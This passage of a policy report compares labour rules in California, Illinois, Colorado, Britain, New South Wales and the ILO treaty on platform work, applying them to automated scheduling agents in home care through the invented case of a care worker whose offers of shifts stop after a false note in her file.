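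Researchers could repeat the experiment in home care without much trouble. Workers, coordinators and a few clients could use a simulated week of visits to decide together how much extra travel is worthwhile to send a care worker the client knows, and when a late arrival should count.

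## Labour rules in the United States, Britain, Australia and at the ILO

Outside the EU, California has written rules on dismissal by software, Britain on working hours and New South Wales on workplace safety. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted a treaty on platform work. Several of these rules take effect only in 2027 or later. Few clearly cover the easiest way for an agent to harm a care worker, which is to stop offering her shifts.

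### Dismissal by software in California

California's legislature passed a first "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 7, in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have stopped companies from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). It would also have required employers to tell workers in advance that they used such systems, HR Dive reports. Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind the bill, said hundreds of "bossware" products were available and some had led to accidental dismissals.

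Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. He shared McNerney's concerns but called the restrictions "overly broad" and thought that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency partly covered the issue. *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025), a note by the law firm Mintz, points out that he did not say how much they would cover. According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, he also objected that companies would have had to announce even "the most innocuous tools", such as basic scheduling software. That is a poor example in home care, where the schedule determines what a worker without guaranteed hours earns.

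On 30 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 947, a narrower successor that applies from 1 July 2027. Unions had told him that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support for his expected presidential run. He signed seven and vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers, according to Johnson (2026), *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) gives the enacted text. An employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must:

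- have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind it or other evidence such as a supervisor's evaluation
- disregard the software's output if that person cannot corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading
- tell the employee in writing, at the time of the decision, that it relied on software and whom she can contact
- describe the employee's own data to her if she asks

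The act also bans employers from using software to infer an employee's protected status, such as a disability, or to predict that someone will exercise a legal right and then act against her. These rules apply to employers of any size, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The act's definition of an automated system includes "data analytics", so it probably covers the simple punctuality scores that the EU's AI Act leaves out. An employer could still argue that its score is only a "calculator", which the California act excludes.

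The duty to corroborate is weakened because the act lets the reviewer rely on personnel files and on the data the software used. If an agent recommends dismissing a care worker because her file contains three notes about late cancellations, the reviewer could open the file, find the same notes and approve the dismissal. The act does not require the reviewer to check the roster or speak to the worker, as a careful reviewer would.

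Another provision helps workers more. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Putting the burden on the employer is sensible because the employer has the logs.

The legislature weakened SB 947 before passing it. Earlier versions entitled workers to a copy of the last 12 months of their data, but the final act entitles them only to a description. Earlier versions also let workers sue for damages. Under the final act, the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors handle enforcement, and the penalty is $500 per violation. A care worker who loses 15 hours a week at $20 an hour loses $600 in two weeks, which is more than the penalty, although CDF Labor Law says the commissioner can also order remedies such as reinstatement.

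Lawmakers also removed "deactivation", the closing of a worker's account, and replaced "worker" with "employee". Both changes weaken the act for nurses who find shifts through apps as contractors. Some may still qualify as employees, because the act's definition of employment includes permitting someone to work, and California courts have read that wording broadly.

For most home care workers, the bigger gap is that the act covers only discipline and dismissal. An earlier version defined employment decisions to include hours, schedules and access to work, according to the California Senate (2026). Under the final text, a company could say that its agent disciplined nobody and merely rang other people first. A worker could reply that losing half her hours because of a note calling her unreliable amounts to discipline. That argument is reasonable, but no court has tested it because the act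 is not yet in operation.

### Emotions and clinical decisions

Newsom signed two other bills that affect care work. AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance to recognise, infer or predict workers' emotional states, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored it. Johnson spoke to Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente and whose hoarse voice has caused her problems with technology that scores her empathy. The ban could also apply to a retention agent that rings care workers and estimates how unhappy they are. If it covers what workers say as well as how they sound, it goes further than the EU's ban, which is limited to biometric data.

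AB 1979 bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from letting AI perform clinical functions that legally require a licence, or direct or supervise unlicensed staff in performing them, according to Paubox (2026), which described the bill before Newsom signed it. An agent could therefore ring a nursing assistant to ask her to cover a ward, but it could not tell her to do something that only a nurse may do. Licensing boards will enforce the rule from January 2027.

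The organisations Paubox lists do not include home care companies. Yet home care workers are mostly unlicensed and work alone, so they may be more likely than hospital staff to ask an agent what to do. If a client with diabetes seems drowsy and the worker rings the office at six in the morning, an agent may be the only one to answer. A company should program the agent to connect her to a nurse or the emergency services, whether or not the law requires it.

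The union National Nurses United backed another bill, AB 2575, which it said affirms health care workers' right to override unsafe AI outputs without retaliation. The April 2026 version would require clinics and hospitals to tell staff that they may override the software when their judgement or the standard of care calls for it (California Assembly, 2026). The same protection would suit care coordinators. For example, if the roster program sends a new worker to a client who panics around strangers, the coordinator should be able to change the assignment without filling in a form.

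### Illinois, Colorado and Washington

Since January 2026 the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or the terms of employment, even unintentionally. Employers must also tell workers that they use AI for these purposes. The law forbids using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. An AI agent that manages home care workers has a legitimate reason to use their addresses when it ranks them by travel time, but it could break the law if it learned to avoid workers from certain neighbourhoods.

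The Illinois rules would help most when an agent's mistakes follow a pattern. If an agent marked down every worker who mentioned a hospital, disabled people would be heavily affected. A worker with a single false note in her file would have no claim unless the note was connected to a protected characteristic.

In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law covering AI used for important decisions in several areas, including employment. As passed, it required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination, explain adverse decisions, and let people correct their data and appeal to a human reviewer where feasible. In 2025, lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026. Like California's retreat from SB 7, the delay followed business complaints that the rules were too broad and costly.

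The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The day before Newsom signed the California bills, Trump praised "self-regulation" at a meeting with technology executives, according to a union leader quoted by the California federation.

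### Guaranteed hours in Britain

Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025, a worker on a zero-hours or low-hours contract who regularly works more than the contract guarantees will have a right to an offer of guaranteed hours that reflects her regular hours. She will also have a right to reasonable notice of shifts, and to payment if her employer cancels, moves or shortens one at short notice. The government planned to introduce these rights in 2027 and to measure regular hours over 12 weeks.

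These rights apply whether a person or an agent drew up the roster. Ruth, the invented care worker in Cork, stopped getting offers of extra visits from her agent because of a false note. Suppose she worked in Cardiff instead, and had been working about 30 hours on a contract that guaranteed 15. If 15 hours counted as low under the regulations, her company would have to offer her a contract for about 30. If she accepted, the company would owe her those hours even if its software ranked her last.

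The payment for cancelled shifts would not help Ruth, because her agent never cancelled anything she had accepted. It just stopped ringing. The guaranteed hours might not help her either if the 12-week period began when the calls stopped, because she would then be recorded as regularly working 15 hours. A company could also avoid offering guaranteed hours by setting its agent to spread extra visits so thinly that nobody built up a regular pattern. An inspector would have to compare the logs of many workers to detect this.

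The act also lets the government create a negotiating body for adult social care in England, where unions and employers would agree sector-wide pay and conditions. Ministers could then make an agreement legally binding, including on companies with no union members. They have set aside £500 million for a first agreement, planned for 2028. It will probably be mostly about pay, and unpaid travel time is an obvious next subject. If the body's remit is wide enough, it could also agree rules for software, such as a ban on counting sick leave against a reliability score. Sector-wide bargaining suits home care because staff usually work alone, and a union would find it hard to organise small companies one by one.

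Before the 2024 election, Labour promised to require employers to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology. The act does not include this requirement. A British care company can introduce a new tracking app without its workers' agreement, subject to data protection law and any union contract.

### Safety duties in New South Wales

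The Australian state of New South Wales has amended its work safety law to require businesses to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that allocating work through a "digital work system" does not put workers' health and safety at risk. Such a system can be an algorithm, AI, automation, an online platform or ordinary software, so the duty applies even when a company uses a simple formula.

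A business has to consider whether its system creates excessive workloads, uses unreasonable measures to track performance, monitors people excessively or discriminates. Union officials who hold a permit to enter workplaces can, under certain conditions, require help to inspect a system when they suspect a breach. This lets someone other than the employer see the settings, which an individual worker would rarely be able to do.

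The safety duty covers problems that explanations cannot solve, such as rosters with too little driving time and scores that encourage workers to rush. Under it, the company should look for these problems before anyone complains.

Its limits come from the same idea. Losing income is not in itself an injury, and a company can argue that sending a worker fewer visits lowers her workload. The phrase "reasonably practicable" also lets a company weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk. Inspectors, unions and courts will have to work out what the phrase means for a company with two people in the office.

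### The ILO treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026, the ILO's conference of governments, employers and unions adopted Convention No. 193, a treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to De Stefano's *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026). De Stefano, a labour lawyer who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, calls the convention the first international labour standard devoted to platform work. The United States voted against it, according to the law firm Littler (2026).

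The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) binds only countries that ratify it. It comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it cannot apply anywhere before June 2027. It does not mention care or domestic work by name, but it covers paid work in "a specific geographic location" as well as online, and De Stefano takes this to include care and domestic work that people get through platforms. It covers both employees and self-employed workers, but not websites that only display advertisements.

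The treaty's definition of a platform may also cover ordinary home care companies. It includes any company that uses digital technologies and automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work at a client's request, so Ruth's company fits if its agent decides whom to send. Governments probably did not have traditional care agencies in mind, and the treaty lets them exclude limited categories of platform or worker after consulting both sides. *Same Algorithm, Different Rights*, a Wolters Kluwer commentary, objects to distinguishing platforms from other companies at all, because automated management carries risks in both.

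Countries that ratify the convention must make platforms tell workers, before they start, that automated systems monitor them, evaluate them or make decisions about their work. Platforms must also say how far these systems affect working conditions and access to work. The treaty doesn't mention AI explicitly, but ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that it applies to systems that use AI. Bot Populi points out that platforms need not reveal what the algorithm aims to achieve, what categories of data it uses or what part people play. A care platform could therefore tell its workers that software affects which visits they get without mentioning the 25-point penalty for a note about cancelling.

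Under the treaty, a worker can ask for a written explanation of an automated decision that significantly harms her working arrangements or her access to work. Her right to have the decision reviewed is narrower, covering only unpaid money, a suspended or closed account, and the end of her engagement. If an agent merely stops offering her visits, she can learn why, but the treaty does not require anyone to review the decision. Countries can add that right, as the EU has in its Platform Work Directive.

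Some of the treaty's most useful provisions for care workers concern danger. A worker may leave a situation she reasonably believes poses an imminent and serious danger to her life or health, without "undue consequences". De Stefano applies this to automated penalties and gives the example of a domestic worker who should not have to enter an unsafe home. If a care worker leaves a house because the client's son has a knife, the software should not count the visit as a cancellation. Platforms must also protect workers from violence and harassment by clients. De Stefano argues that a domestic-work platform should not send a worker back to a home where she has reported harassment.

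### One worker's lost shifts under four designs

An agent can withdraw work by cancelling a shift the worker has accepted or by no longer offering her extra shifts. The table shows what each set of rules would probably require, assuming it is in force and applies to her.

| Rules | The agent cancels an accepted shift | The agent stops offering extra shifts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 947 | Human corroboration and a notice, if the cancellation counts as discipline | The same, but discipline is harder to show |
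| Illinois | Notice that the employer uses AI, and no discriminatory effect | The same |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act | Payment, if the notice was too short | An offer of guaranteed hours, if her earlier hours qualify |
| New South Wales | Prevention of risks to her health and safety | The same |
| ILO treaty | A written explanation, if she asks and the effect is significant | The same |

Most of these rules follow one of four designs, and Ruth's case shows where each would have taken effect. Her calls stopped in early May because a late-April note recorded the office's double booking and a hospital scan as her fault.

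Rights to notice and appeal would have let Ruth ask for the reason afterwards, find the note and dispute it. But she didn't know software was ranking her, and the ILO treaty provides for an explanation only on request. A better rule would make the company contact any worker whose offers fell by half for four weeks. Ruth would still have lost a month's extra pay, but she would have heard in early June.

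A duty to prevent harm would have applied before the agent made its first call. The company would have had to consider that taking off 25 points for a cancellation encourages people to work while ill, and it should then have exempted cancellations for sickness and medical appointments. The double booking would still have gone into her file as her fault, because a general assessment of the system would not have checked individual notes.

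Limits on automation work only if they apply to the right decision. A rule that a person must approve every withdrawal of work would not have covered Ruth's case, because the agent withdrew nothing and rang five other people instead. A more useful rule would stop the software from using any judgement about a worker's reliability until a supervisor had signed it. The company kept the recording of the first call for 30 days, so in late April the supervisor could still have listened to it and heard that the office had caused the problem.

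Bargaining could have changed the penalty. A union might have agreed that a cancellation counts only if the worker gives less than 24 hours' notice, in which case the one for the hospital scan would not have counted. It could also have insisted that workers see every note that affects their score. SB 947 allows a union contract to replace the act if the contract explicitly waives it, sets pay and conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". A strong union can therefore obtain rules that fit care better than the general law does, though a weak one might trade the protection away for a small pay rise.

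Britain's guaranteed hours differ from all of these designs. The company could keep its false note and its crude formula, but it would have to pay for about 30 hours whether or not it used them. This may help a worker whose main problem is lost income more than an explanation would. It would not repair her reputation, which could still keep her from getting a promotion or a place on a training course.

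### The employers' case

Employers object first to the cost. To prepare for SB 947, CDF Labor Law advises companies to list every tool that scores, ranks, flags, schedules or evaluates workers, train reviewers, document each review, draft notices and reread their contracts with software suppliers. A hospital group can give this work to its legal department, but a home care company with one coordinator might have to pay a lawyer. However, the act requires a human check and notice only if software plays the main part in disciplining or dismissing someone.

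Broad duties to notify could produce too many notices in home care. Suppose a company has 20 visits to cover in a day, and for each one the agent rings five of the 12 workers who are qualified and free. If the company had to explain itself to the seven it did not ring, it would send 140 notices a day, which would take more than four and a half hours to check at two minutes each. Newsom's concern about unfocused notices was reasonable, but a narrower rule would address it better than leaving schedules out of the law altogether. Under such a rule, a company could automatically notify only the few workers whose offers had dropped sharply over several weeks.

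Employers also worry about slower cover for clients. That would be a real problem if a manager had to approve every early-morning call, but neither SB 947 nor the ILO treaty requires approval before an agent offers someone a shift. A supervisor can check the notes behind the ranking during office hours, days before anyone calls in sick, so delay is a weak argument against requiring people to check the judgements that the offers depend on.

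The British rules on cancelled shifts create a more difficult cost. Suppose a client goes into hospital an hour before a worker is due. The company would probably have to pay her for the visit, but a council that pays only for delivered care would pay the company nothing. Employers are right that the law shifts a loss onto them that they did not cause, but without it the loss usually falls on the worker, who did not cause it either. Councils could solve most of the problem by paying for visits cancelled at short notice, though that would leave them less money for other care.

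Staff shortages strengthen the employers' argument in one respect, because a company with unfilled posts may accept fewer clients if compliance takes up a coordinator's time. On the other hand, more predictable hours might persuade some workers to stay. Most of these rules have yet to begin, so neither side has results to point to. False records also do employers more harm during a shortage, because the software passes over people like Ruth who could have covered a visit.
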